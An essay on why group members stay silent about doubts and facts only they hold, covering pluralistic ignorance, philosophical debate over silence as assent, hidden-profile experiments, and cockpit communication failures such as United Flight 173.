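*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024), a chapter first published in 1991, describes this mistake in a lecture hall. The professor asks for questions. Most of the students are lost, but nobody raises a hand for fear of looking stupid, and each student concludes from the silence that the others understand.

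The two psychologists had already tested the idea in experiments published in 1987. They gave small groups of students an article they had made almost impossible to understand, and invited anyone who had serious trouble with it to ask for help. Nobody did. On average, the students still thought the others had understood the article better than they had.

Miller and McFarland trace the mistake to how people see their own shyness. In related studies, people rated themselves as more hesitant and self-conscious than the average person, which can't be true of people in general. A student who thinks he is unusually easy to embarrass can explain his own silence that way. That reason doesn't seem to fit the other students, so the obvious explanation for their silence is that they understood.

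The students in that experiment had little to lose by staying confused, so the result shows how easily the mistake arises but not how long it would last among colleagues. In a community it can apparently last for years. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a 1993 study in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an eleven-point scale, students rated their own comfort at a little over 5 and the average student's at about 7.

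The best workplace evidence comes from company boards. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company, at more than 200 midsized public companies. When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how much their fellow directors shared their worries about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those worries at board meetings, and the company was more likely to stick with the strategy.

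These results rest partly on what directors said about themselves. Directors of a struggling company have a reason to remember having been worried, and if they all exaggerate how worried they were, they will all seem to have underestimated each other's worry. Exaggeration doesn't explain as easily why boards that misjudged each other more also changed course less, so Westphal and Bednar are probably right about at least some of the effect. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* proposes that stock analysts make the same mistake when they privately doubt companies' plans to buy back their own shares.

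One objection can end the loop by revealing that others share the same doubts, but it can also cause the conflict that the objector may have feared. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a nonprofit group called PEERS, whose board was going along with something unlawful. When one member finally objected, several others quickly agreed that they had been uncomfortable too. But the row that followed between her and other board members was the beginning of the end for PEERS.

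### How much silence proves

An engineer can learn something from her colleagues' silence, but how much depends on how likely they would be to object if something were wrong.

Suppose 30 percent of plans have a serious flaw, and people object to 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 700 are sound, and 630 of those pass in silence. If people object to 90 percent of the flawed plans, only 30 of the 300 pass in silence, so the chance that a plan nobody objected to is flawed is 30/660, or about 4.5 percent. If people object to only 20 percent of the flawed plans, 240 pass in silence, and the chance is 240/870, or about 28 percent.

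| How often a real flaw draws an objection | Chance of a flaw if nobody objects | Chance of a flaw if somebody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

A chair who doesn't know which row describes her group can't tell what a quiet meeting means. In the 20 percent group, she learns almost nothing from silence, but an objection should still raise her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to 46 percent.

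Real groups differ this much. In Barzallo Salazar's study, 82 percent of the surgical students who were encouraged to speak up did so, compared with 30 percent of those who were discouraged. Suppose again that 30 percent of plans are flawed and that students object to 10 percent of sound ones. If an encouraged student stays silent, the chance that the plan is flawed falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If a discouraged student stays silent, it falls only to 25 percent.

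The arithmetic also shows why it matters that people think they are shyer than everyone else. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody ever objects to a sound plan, that all nine of the engineer's colleagues would notice a real flaw, and that each decides alone whether to mention it. She initially puts the chance of a flaw at 30 percent. If she imagines that each colleague would speak up half the time, the chance of all nine keeping quiet about a flaw is 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500, so she ought to conclude from their silence that the plan is fine. If each would really speak up only 5 percent of the time, all nine would keep quiet about a flaw 63 percent of the time, and the chance that there is one is still 21 percent. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but in the first she overestimates how readily her colleagues speak up.

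After something goes wrong, a chair can get a rough idea of how often her group speaks up by asking who had expected it and whom they told. People will overstate what they foresaw, so the answers will make the group look more silent than it was. Asking is still better than assuming that silence means the same thing in every group.

### May others take silence as assent?

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks that people are normally entitled to take silence as acceptance. He developed the argument most fully in a 2020 book, and Klieber (2024) sets it out in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. Goldberg argues that conversation is cooperative, and that a listener who silently rejects a claim is being uncooperative, because he leaves others with a false idea of his view and perhaps of the subject. A speaker may therefore expect listeners who disagree to say so, and may take their silence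 as acceptance. If Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing, Charly may assume that Burcu accepts his claim.

Goldberg says that people do read silence as agreement. He finds proverbs to that effect in ten languages, and some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects. People are entitled to read silence this way by default, but not if objecting would be difficult, improper or harmful to the objector, if the matter is trivial, or if the people involved aren't really having a cooperative conversation.

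In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) replies that these exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People may hold back so that others will listen when they do object, as a parent might with a teenager. They may also lack the standing to object, be shy, or come from a culture in which silence can politely express disagreement. Often they are tired or thinking about something else. Lackey says she can hardly tell when members of her own family are preoccupied, so a speaker usually can't know whether an exception applies. She also doubts Goldberg's evidence. When Martin Luther King said that "there comes a time when silence is betrayal", he was urging Americans to speak out against the Vietnam War, which would have been unnecessary if people ordinarily objected to what they rejected.

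Goldberg answers that other defaults hold despite many exceptions. For example, people are generally entitled to believe what others tell them, even though speakers may lie or get things wrong. In the chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*, he also argues that the entitlement to treat silence as acceptance helps explain what is bad about silencing people, since others will then assume they accepted what they had no chance to reject. Alessandra Tanesini argues in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* that Goldberg's norm itself promotes silencing where power is unequal.

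Klieber objects that silence can clearly express disagreement. When Ruth tells her father over dinner that she is getting married, he looks at her for an uncomfortably long time without a word, and she answers, "Whether you like it or not!" He could easily have spoken, yet nobody thinks he agreed. But his silence was conspicuous because Ruth was waiting for him to reply. In a meeting of twelve, nobody is waiting for a particular member to speak, so a doubter's silence looks the same as everyone else's.

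Part of the dispute is about how often doubters speak. Goldberg's default is a good guess in groups where most of them do, and a bad one in the groups Lackey has in mind. Evidence from workplaces suggests that Lackey's kind of group is common enough that a chair shouldn't rely on the default when a mistake would be serious. A chair who is entitled to assume agreement can also be wrong. *Moral Responsibility, Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement* describes cases where people who have been silenced know something that would have prevented a harmful decision. The person who made the decision may be blameless for assuming that they agreed, but the harm still happens.

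Lackey also argues, in *The Duty to Object* (2018), that people have a duty to object to what they take to be false or unwarranted. In *Silence and Objecting*, she argues that this duty is greater for people of higher status, because they are more likely to change minds and have less to lose. For example, if a colleague makes a sexist remark, a tenured white male professor may have a greater duty to object than his black, female junior colleague. Lackey cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. Rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to white men with many followers significantly reduced the recipients' use of slurs.

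Leaders are advised to speak last so that they don't start a cascade, but a leader can mention his doubts early without giving his verdict. Doing so shows junior colleagues that doubting is allowed and, as with Asch's partners, spares them from being the first to voice doubt.

### Facts that only one person holds

A group can miss important facts even when nobody is afraid or embarrassed to speak. Suppose three managers must choose between two suppliers, A and B. All three know the same four points in B's favour. Each also knows two points in A's favour that the other two don't. Each manager therefore sees four points for B and two for A, and prefers B. Between them, they know six points for A and four for B. If all the points matter equally, A is the better choice, but no manager can find this out alone.

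Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. An ordinary discussion is unlikely to solve it. Garold Stasser, who devised such problems with William Titus, explained why with a simple model of who mentions what. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it. If n people know it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

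1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each manager has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know (p = 0.3), a fact that all three know comes up 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent of the time. On average, the discussion includes 2.6 of the four shared points for B and 1.8 of the six unshared points for A. The managers come away thinking that B did better in a fair discussion, although nobody deliberately hid anything.

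For the discussion to include more points for A than for B on average, each manager would have to mention at least 63 percent of what she knows. Even a manager who remembered everything she had read and heard would still need to hear at least three of the other two managers' four points for A before she counted more points for A than for B. If each manager has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any point she knows, the chance of that is about 8 percent.

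Adding people to a group doesn't help bring out facts that only one member knows. With six managers, a fact they all know comes up 88 percent of the time, while a fact that only one knows still comes up 30 percent. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups in experiments have typically talked longer and spent a larger share of the discussion on facts everyone already knew, without necessarily bringing out more of the other facts.

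#### The student president experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

In some groups, all four members read everything about the candidates. In others, each member read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and different members read different pairs. In some of these groups, each member also read all of candidate B's good points but only one of his four bad ones, which made B look better than he was. Together, the four members still had the full profiles, and Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that the others might know things they didn't.

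Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read all the information, 83 percent chose candidate A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. Where the researchers had made candidate B look good, 61 percent of members preferred him before the discussion and 75 percent afterwards. Members of the groups with divided information also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion, which most of them had already read, but showed no comparable gain in knowledge of his bad points, which would have been new to them.

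Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more facts, so in some groups they gave two members information that favoured B and the other two information that favoured C. These groups chose A even less often than the other groups with divided information, 12 percent of the time against 24 percent, though the difference could easily be due to chance. All seven groups with divided information that chose A included at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

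Candidate A was "best" only in the sense of having the most qualities that other students had rated as desirable, and a third of the people who read everything about all three candidates still preferred someone else. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs (2025)*, which tests groups of AI language models on hidden profiles, suggests a stricter standard. Roughly, at least 80 percent of those who know everything should get the answer right alone, and no more than 20 percent of those who know only their own part should. Stasser and Titus's problem narrowly fails both tests, but the gap between 83 and 18 percent is too large for this to explain it away.

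Later studies support this. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same full information. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the amount of unshared information that groups brought out and the quality of their decisions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The proportion of the discussion spent on unshared information was more weakly correlated with quality, at 0.25. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much they went over what everyone already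 knew.

### Facts that people mention and others ignore

Sharing all the facts does not always lead a group to the right choice. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which the group had shared all of it. Those whose initial information pointed to the wrong candidate still hardly ever picked the right one. They had formed a preference, and they gave more weight to the facts that supported it.

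Nadira Faulmüller and her colleagues later estimated that this habit alone would cause almost half of all groups to fail even if they exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly. If that is about right, encouraging people to speak would solve only part of a group's problem.

Repetition makes matters worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for hearing the same point from several others. The facts that people repeat most are also the ones that everyone already knows.

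Colleagues also reward one another for confirming what they already think. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues review, people thought more highly of a partner who mentioned facts supporting their own preference. Those who received supportive feedback also rated themselves as more competent and went on to discuss more facts of the same kind. Nobody in the experiment punished disagreement, so people seem to learn from mild approval alone which facts are welcome.

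A group's response to a fact also depends on who mentions it. In a study described in Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* (2007), Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips asked people to rank items by how useful they would be for escaping an Australian bushfire, first alone and then in groups. Each group's "expert" was the member whose own ranking was closest to that of real survival specialists. Men and women did equally well on the task, but groups judged women experts to be less expert than women who were not experts, and groups with a woman expert performed worse than groups with a male expert. The women experts also reported less confidence in their influence. After enough experiences like this, a woman who knows the answer may stop offering it, and her group may mistake her silence for agreement.

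A manager looking into a bad decision should find out whether anyone mentioned the missing fact. If nobody did, the remedy is to draw out what people know. If somebody did and the group passed over it, encouraging that person to speak up won't solve the problem, because the others can ignore her again.

### Getting hidden doubts and facts into the open

Telling people about pluralistic ignorance may weaken it. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, had some new students discuss how people misjudge their classmates' attitudes to drinking, while others discussed how to make sensible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misjudgment reported drinking less than the others. Their estimates of other students' attitudes hadn't changed much, but they seemed to feel less bound by those attitudes. Before a decision, a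 chair could likewise tell the meeting that people often have doubts they assume nobody shares.

A private ballot gives the group more direct evidence. If seven of ten members write that they doubt the launch date, they immediately stop reading each other's silence as agreement, because each learns that others have doubts too. But a ballot can make a hidden profile worse. In the supplier example, all three managers would vote for B, and their unanimity would look like strong evidence for the wrong choice. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example with three jurors. All three know the same two facts that suggest guilt, and each also knows one fact suggesting innocence that the others don't. A vote would convict the suspect, even if it were weighted by each juror's confidence, but the jurors might acquit him if they shared all their evidence.

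Announcing preferences early is also harmful in itself. When Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people invented information about which option the other members preferred, 28 percent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 percent of people who heard nothing about preferences. The invented preferences lowered the success rate even when one of them was for the right answer. In groups that met face to face, 40 percent found the best option if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 percent if they exchanged preferences first.

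So it is better to ask people to write down what they know and what worries them than to ask which option they favour. The managers' notes would then contain all six points for A, and a doubter could still raise a concern without being the first to say it aloud. Any vote can come after everyone has read the notes.

Telling the group who knows what also helps. A manager who assumes that everybody has seen her two points has no particular reason to mention them. If the chair announces that this manager is the only one who has visited A's factory, she knows that the group won't hear about the factory unless she tells them, and the others have a reason to take her report seriously. In Stasser's model, this raises p for the facts that only one person holds. If p for those facts rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the managers would hear an average of 4.2 of the six points for A and 2.6 of the four for B. Nicholson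 and colleagues list this kind of announcement among the few measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Another is having groups rank all the options instead of picking one, which makes them discuss the ones they don't like.

Holding groups accountable to an outside audience improved neither their exchange of information nor their decisions. Having each member argue for a different candidate brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions, presumably because people still judged the facts by their earlier preferences. Nicholson and colleagues had more success asking groups to imagine that the decision they had just made had gone badly wrong and to explain why. This gave members a reason to look for facts against their own choice, and in a hiring task it improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

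#### Confidence that tracks knowledge

Groups often don't know who is best informed, so they listen to whoever sounds surest. Barbara Mellers and Ike Silver describe an experiment on when this works in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the population of Madagascar or the diameter of Neptune, and to write down each estimate and how confident they were. Small groups then talked for two or three minutes, and everyone wrote down a new estimate.

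Discussion improved the groups' average estimates on some questions and made them much worse on others. It tended to help when the members with better first estimates were also more confident. Mellers and Silver looked at members' confidence relative to one another, not the group's overall confidence. When the best-informed member was the least confident, the others followed someone else.

Differences in ability cause a related problem. In experiments on visual judgments, pairs with similar ability did better together than either person did alone, but unequal pairs did worse than their better member, according to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*. A likely reason is that people assume "fairly sure" means the same thing whoever says it, even when one of them is wrong much more often.

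Mellers suggests asking everyone to think of at least one reason they might be wrong, getting an estimate and the reasons for it from every member, including the shy ones, and having members change their estimates only if they trust the reasons behind someone else's. She and Silver were still testing these suggestions at the time of the interview. Groups can't easily tell whether a discussion has helped. In the experiment, their confidence rose about 90 percent of the time, but their estimates improved only 55 to 60 percent of the time.

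## Co-pilots who stay silent: accident records and surveys

Airline accident investigators have better evidence of who knew what than a manager looking into a bad office decision, who has to rely on memories and old emails. Investigators can often work out what the instruments showed, and the cockpit voice recorder has usually preserved what the crew said.

A modern airliner is flown by a captain and a more junior first officer. Both are qualified to fly it, and they usually take turns from one flight to the next. The pilot flying handles the controls, while the pilot monitoring runs through the checklists, watches the instruments and must challenge any error the pilot flying makes. The captain stays in command whoever is flying.

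First officers have few of the usual reasons to stay silent. They are trained to recognise errors, they see the same instruments as the captain, and they would be in the same crash. Their employers also expect them to speak. In 1978, United Airlines' manual told crew members to advise the captain immediately of any departure from procedures or safe practices. In the rule for one speaker, b is about as large as it can be, since a first officer who is right may save his own life. He also has only one colleague beside him, so he faces no majority. If he stays silent, the likely reasons are the personal cost of speaking, deference to the captain, or a failure to notice the problem.

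Investigators can't fully separate these reasons using a voice recorder, because it captures what pilots said and not what they were thinking. They had this problem in the best-known case.

### United 173

On the evening of 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. The DC-8's cockpit crew were the captain, the first officer, who was flying, and a flight engineer, who managed systems such as fuel. When the landing gear went down, the crew heard a thump and felt the aircraft swing to one side, and only one of the lights that confirm the wheels are locked came on. The captain decided to circle at 5,000 feet while they looked into the problem.

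According to *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for roughly an hour. The crew needed less than half that time to finish their checks, and indicators on the wings showed that the main wheels were down and locked. But the captain wanted to give the flight attendants plenty of time to prepare the passengers for a rough landing, and he set no deadline. He told the airline he expected to land at about 18:05.

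The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022) lists the crew's remarks about fuel beside the amount that probably remained. Dividing that amount by the burn rate gives the flying time they had left.

| Time | Remark | Fuel left (pounds) | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:46:52 | First officer asks the flight engineer how much fuel there is; he says 5,000 | 5,735 | 26 |
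| 17:48:54 | First officer asks the captain what the fuel shows; he says five | 5,287 | 24 |
| 17:50:20 | Flight engineer says another fifteen minutes will "really run us low on fuel" | 4,972 | 23 |
| 17:56:53 | First officer asks again; the flight engineer says 4,000 | 3,531 | 16 |
| 18:02:22 | Flight engineer says, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | 2,325 | 11 |

The captain answered the last remark with "Okay" and explained what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport and heading away from it. Four minutes later, when it was 17 miles out, he announced that they would head in to land, and almost at once an engine began to fail. He asked twice why, and the first officer replied, "Fuel." The other engines failed within minutes, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb six miles from the airport.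 Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

The crew mentioned fuel at least five times in sixteen minutes, but nearly always as a question or a quantity. The flight engineer's remark at 17:50 came closest to a warning, and nobody said how many minutes were left. A plain warning at 18:02 would have been something like "We have ten minutes of fuel and we must turn back to the airport now." To work that out from "about three on the fuel", the captain, who was thinking about the landing gear, would have had to divide the quantity by the burn rate and compare the answer with the distance to the runway.

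The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain, for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him. It found that the other two crew members contributed by failing either to fully grasp how serious the fuel state was or to get their concern across to him. It didn't choose between these explanations, and there is evidence for both.

The first officer seems to have been worried. He asked about fuel three times in ten minutes, repeated "Fifteen minutes?" when the captain spoke of staying in the air that much longer, and knew why the engine was failing when the captain didn't. But at 18:01 he accepted without comment a controller's instruction to turn away from the airport. The flight engineer seemed baffled when the engines began to fail, and remarked that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden". The NTSB thought that if the crew had understood their situation,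 somebody would have mentioned the time remaining.

Later accounts are more definite. According to a summary in AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report, the first officer knew that the aircraft was low on fuel but failed to say so convincingly. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, an account written for training, suggests that the captain's greater experience may have made the others more likely to rely on his decisions. He had 27,638 flying hours, while the first officer had 5,209 and had been flying the DC-8 in that position for only six months. Deference would be understandable given that gap, but nothing on the recording confirms it.

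The NTSB also considered how the others' behaviour might have affected the captain. A captain who takes the first officer's actions or inaction as a sign that his own judgment is correct may become more confident in a mistake. People misread silence in the same way in meetings, but in the cockpit the silence of one colleague is enough.

### Hints and commands

The flight engineer's remark "about three on the fuel and that's it" is a hint, as the researchers Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu used the word. It states a problem and leaves the listener to work out what to do.

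Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, reported how 157 pilots at three major American airlines, 69 captains and 88 first officers, would correct a colleague. The pilots read eight short descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot was flying and made a mistake, and wrote down exactly what they would say. In one, the other pilot was holding his course towards heavy rain 25 miles ahead, in an area with reported thunderstorms. The most direct answer was a command, such as "Turn 30° right." The least direct was a hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean." Several milder kinds of request fell in between, including what Fischer and Orasanu called crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now."

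Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. Both were more direct when the situation was more dangerous. Commands rose from 47 percent of captains' requests in low-risk incidents to 63 percent in high-risk ones. Crew obligation statements rose from 4 to 16 percent of first officers' requests, but hints were still their most common choice.

Captains gave commands more often than first officers in each analysis, though the size of the gap varied. In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer found that commands made up 36 percent of captains' requests and 10 percent of first officers'. The difference seems to follow rank more than personality or sex. When Fischer and Orasanu compared female pilots with men of similar experience, the female captains gave commands and the female first officers hinted. Pilots from three European countries showed the same pattern less strongly,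 and in one group the first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

A newspaper writer concluded in 1999 that first officers are too timid, and Fischer and Orasanu objected in a letter published in the Los Angeles Times, *Research Doesn't Back Conclusions* (1999). They pointed out that their definition of a hint includes "You are 15 knots too slow," which is often enough to get the captain to speed up. Only 38 percent of the American first officers' responses were hints. The study also covered only first reactions, and gave no reason to think that first officers would keep hinting after a hint had failed.

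Captains may even prefer hints to commands from first officers. In another part of the research, 63 pilots rated how well each kind of message from a colleague of the other rank would get them to act, and captains rated hints above commands. Both ranks thought crew obligation statements were more effective than commands, even in high-risk incidents. Pilots rated a request higher when it included a reason, and they didn't think the reason made it less direct.

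The ratings are biased against commands, however, because the researchers defined an effective message as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". The pilots also read the messages at leisure. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* presents the research as a guide for training crews, and it is probably a good one for most errors. But the captain of United 173 was preoccupied, and getting his attention mattered more than keeping the atmosphere pleasant.

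The two hints also differ in how much the captain has to work out. A captain who hears that he is 15 knots too slow knows immediately what to do, but one who hears that there are 3,000 pounds of fuel left first has to calculate how long it will last. First officers who don't want to give orders could do that calculation themselves and say how many minutes of fuel are left, which is still a hint but much harder to misunderstand.

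### Errors that nobody challenged

One accident can't show how often first officers fail to speak up. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including United 173. These were all the U.S. airline accidents in those years that received a major investigation and in which the agency named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

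The investigators counted 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. They classed 232 as primary errors, such as mishandling the controls, skipping a checklist or making a bad decision. The other 70 were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error, and these occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The NTSB had already named 90 percent of the unchallenged errors as causes of the accidents or contributors to them.

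The remaining 162 of the 232 include some that crews challenged and others for which the investigators lacked the evidence to say either way. Not all 70 failures were cases of silence, since a first officer who never saw that the aircraft was too low and one who saw it and kept quiet would both count as failing to monitor or challenge. The investigators left out errors of perception, attention and reasoning because these rarely leave a trace in the wreckage.

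The sample includes only accidents, so it also leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain corrected the mistake. The study therefore can't measure the share of errors that first officers challenge, but it shows which errors tend to go unchallenged on flights that end in accidents.

The most common unchallenged errors were bad decisions. Crews made 51 errors of this kind, which the NTSB called tactical decision errors, and failed to challenge 28 of them. Twenty of those 28 were failures to act. Most typically, a pilot continued an unstable approach, perhaps too fast or too high, when he should have broken it off and tried again.

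The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the head of the FAA, explains why a captain's failure to act can be hard to challenge. If the captain forgets to switch on a piece of equipment before takeoff, the first officer can point it out, and nobody will argue. If the captain fails to break off an approach, the first officer must decide that this is a mistake and then choose when to say so. The captain may still have seconds or minutes to act, and no event marks the moment to speak, so the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain will correct the problem himself. The objection may also sound like a challenge to the captain's authority, because it concerns his judgment.

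United 173 fits this explanation closely. The captain's mistake was to keep circling. At 17:50, 17:57 and even 18:02, he might have been about to turn towards the airport, and he had been saying all along that he would land at about 18:05. Each time, a first officer could reasonably think he did not need to press the point yet. One remedy is to agree on a limit in advance. If the captain had said at 17:15 that they would start their approach when the fuel reached 6,000 pounds, any delay past that point would have been obvious, and the first officer could have reminded him of his own decision without questioning his judgment.

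### Who was flying

In 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81 percent, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Since pilots usually take turns flying, one would expect about half. The obvious explanation is that first officers are worse at catching captains' errors than captains are at catching first officers' errors.

The NTSB checked other explanations. Captains often keep difficult landings for themselves, some airlines require them to, and captains normally steer the aircraft on the ground. So the investigators set aside 22 accidents in which bad weather played a part, the crew made a causal error while taxiing, or the captain took over the controls. In 13 of the remaining 15, the captain was flying. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, a split this lopsided toward captains would occur by chance only about once in 270 tries. The NTSB still drew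 no conclusion from this finding alone, which was prudent given that it rested on 15 accidents.

Unfamiliarity may also have mattered. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which investigators had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. Two airlines supplied comparable figures. On any given day, about 7 percent of crews at one and 30 percent at the other were new to each other. More than half of the first officers were also in their first year in that position. A new first officer paired with a stranger has to guess how the captain will take criticism, and may stay quiet. But new pairs might also make more errors. In a NASA simulator experiment, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors.

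#### Becker's larger sample

Becker's doctoral thesis at City, University of London, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (2024), covers serious events in commercial aviation around the world from 2000 to 2020. The captain was flying in 71.0 percent of 841 events and in 79.9 percent of hull losses, which are accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond repair. The captain's share rose over the period, although airlines were by then training crews to challenge each other. Becker judged that the pilots could have prevented nearly all of the events, most of which happened in airworthy aircraft during normal operation.

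If captains fly half of all flights, 71 percent means that events were about 2.4 times as common with the captain flying as with the first officer flying. For hull losses, the ratio is about four. Becker checked whether captains fly half by using bird strikes as a control, since who is flying should not affect the chance of hitting a bird. The bird strikes split almost evenly, 14 to 16.

Thirty cases are too few to settle the matter. They make it unlikely that captains do 71 percent of the flying, but they fit 60 percent quite well, and in that case events would be only about 1.6 times as common with the captain flying.

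Missing records are a bigger worry, because it is known who was flying in only 36.6 percent of the events. Out of every 100 events, the captain was known to be flying in about 26 and the first officer in about 11, which leaves 63 unknown. If the unknown events split evenly, the captain's overall share would fall to about 58 percent. The effect would disappear only if first officers had been flying in about 62 percent of the unknown events. That is possible if accounts are more likely to mention who was flying when it was the captain, but it would be a large reversal of the pattern in the known events. The NTSB's much smaller sample, with the role known in every accident, shows the same pattern as Becker's. The effect is probably real, but the captain's true share may be well below 71 percent.

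#### Worse decisions or weaker challenges

Even a real effect doesn't prove that first officers are holding back. If captains and first officers make the same number of serious errors while flying, and a monitoring captain catches 80 percent of the first officer's, then Becker's 71 percent would mean that a monitoring first officer catches only about half of the captain's. But the same figure would result if both caught 80 percent and captains made 2.4 times as many errors while flying as first officers did.

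Captains may perform worse when they are flying than when they are monitoring. In a 1979 NASA simulator experiment, captains who were flying took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine than captains who were monitoring. Flying takes up attention, and the NTSB added that a captain who is flying has to notice that his own plan is failing and abandon it, which may be harder than giving up on somebody else's.

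On either explanation, the captain may be more useful as the monitor, because he has more attention to spare for decisions and can correct the first officer without worrying about rank. An airline might therefore gain by letting first officers do more of the flying in awkward situations, even without knowing which explanation is right. It would gain little if captains are flying in more accidents only because they take on the hardest landings. The first officer also needs the skill to handle the situation, and having the captain monitor is not always enough. On United 173, the first officer was flying when the trouble began, and the captain still lost track of the fuel.

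### Errors that ended harmlessly

Accident records omit the mistakes that somebody caught in time. Pilots can report these confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues studied 200 such reports from 1992 to 1996 in which airline crews had not monitored the aircraft properly. About half of the consequences were departures from the assigned altitude.

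The captain was flying when the error began in 80 of the 150 reports that identified the pilot flying. That share, 53 percent, is far below the 81 percent in the NTSB's accidents. Monitoring may fail about equally often whoever is flying, but errors may be more likely to turn into accidents when the captain is flying, perhaps because the first officer is slower to speak up or the captain is slower to listen.

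The reports also show that many monitoring failures have nothing to do with fear. Crews helped to detect the error in 100 of the 187 reports that covered detection, air traffic controllers in 84 and onboard alarms in 23, with some overlap. In many cases, then, a controller had to tell the pilots what their own instruments were showing. Crews weren't always overloaded either, since in 40 percent of the reports they mentioned at most one other flying task. Encouraging first officers to speak up would do little about an error that neither pilot had seen.

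The reports have several weaknesses as evidence about who was flying. Each gives one person's version, usually unchecked, and people have their own motives for reporting. Sumwalt and colleagues used the first 200 suitable reports out of about 800 and warned that the numbers don't represent all monitoring errors. An error also appears in confidential reports only if somebody knew about it and chose to write it up.

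First officers don't always report errors after a flight. Interviews published in 2025 with 19 first officers working in Turkey, 13 men and six women, covered these unreported errors as well as silence in the cockpit. Once the flight is over, the danger has passed and a report has only a small chance of helping a future crew, but the first officer who writes it still risks trouble with a captain they may fly with again.

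This affects the comparison between 53 and 81 percent. If first officers are especially reluctant to report captains' errors, the system will contain too few cases in which the captain was flying, and the true split may be less even than 80 to 70. Captains would then be making a larger share of the errors at the controls, and the reports would no longer be evidence that weak challenges explain the accidents. Confidential reports alone can't show whether first officers underreport captains' errors in this way.

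An airline could avoid part of the problem by using flight data. Recorders on ordinary flights show when a crew continued an unstable approach, even if the landing went well and nobody mentioned it. They don't show whether the first officer objected, but the airline would at least know which crews to ask.

### The reasons pilots give

In the largest survey of silence among aircrew, reported in 2012, Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew about times when they had felt they should speak up. The crew members had stayed silent half of those times. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressures.

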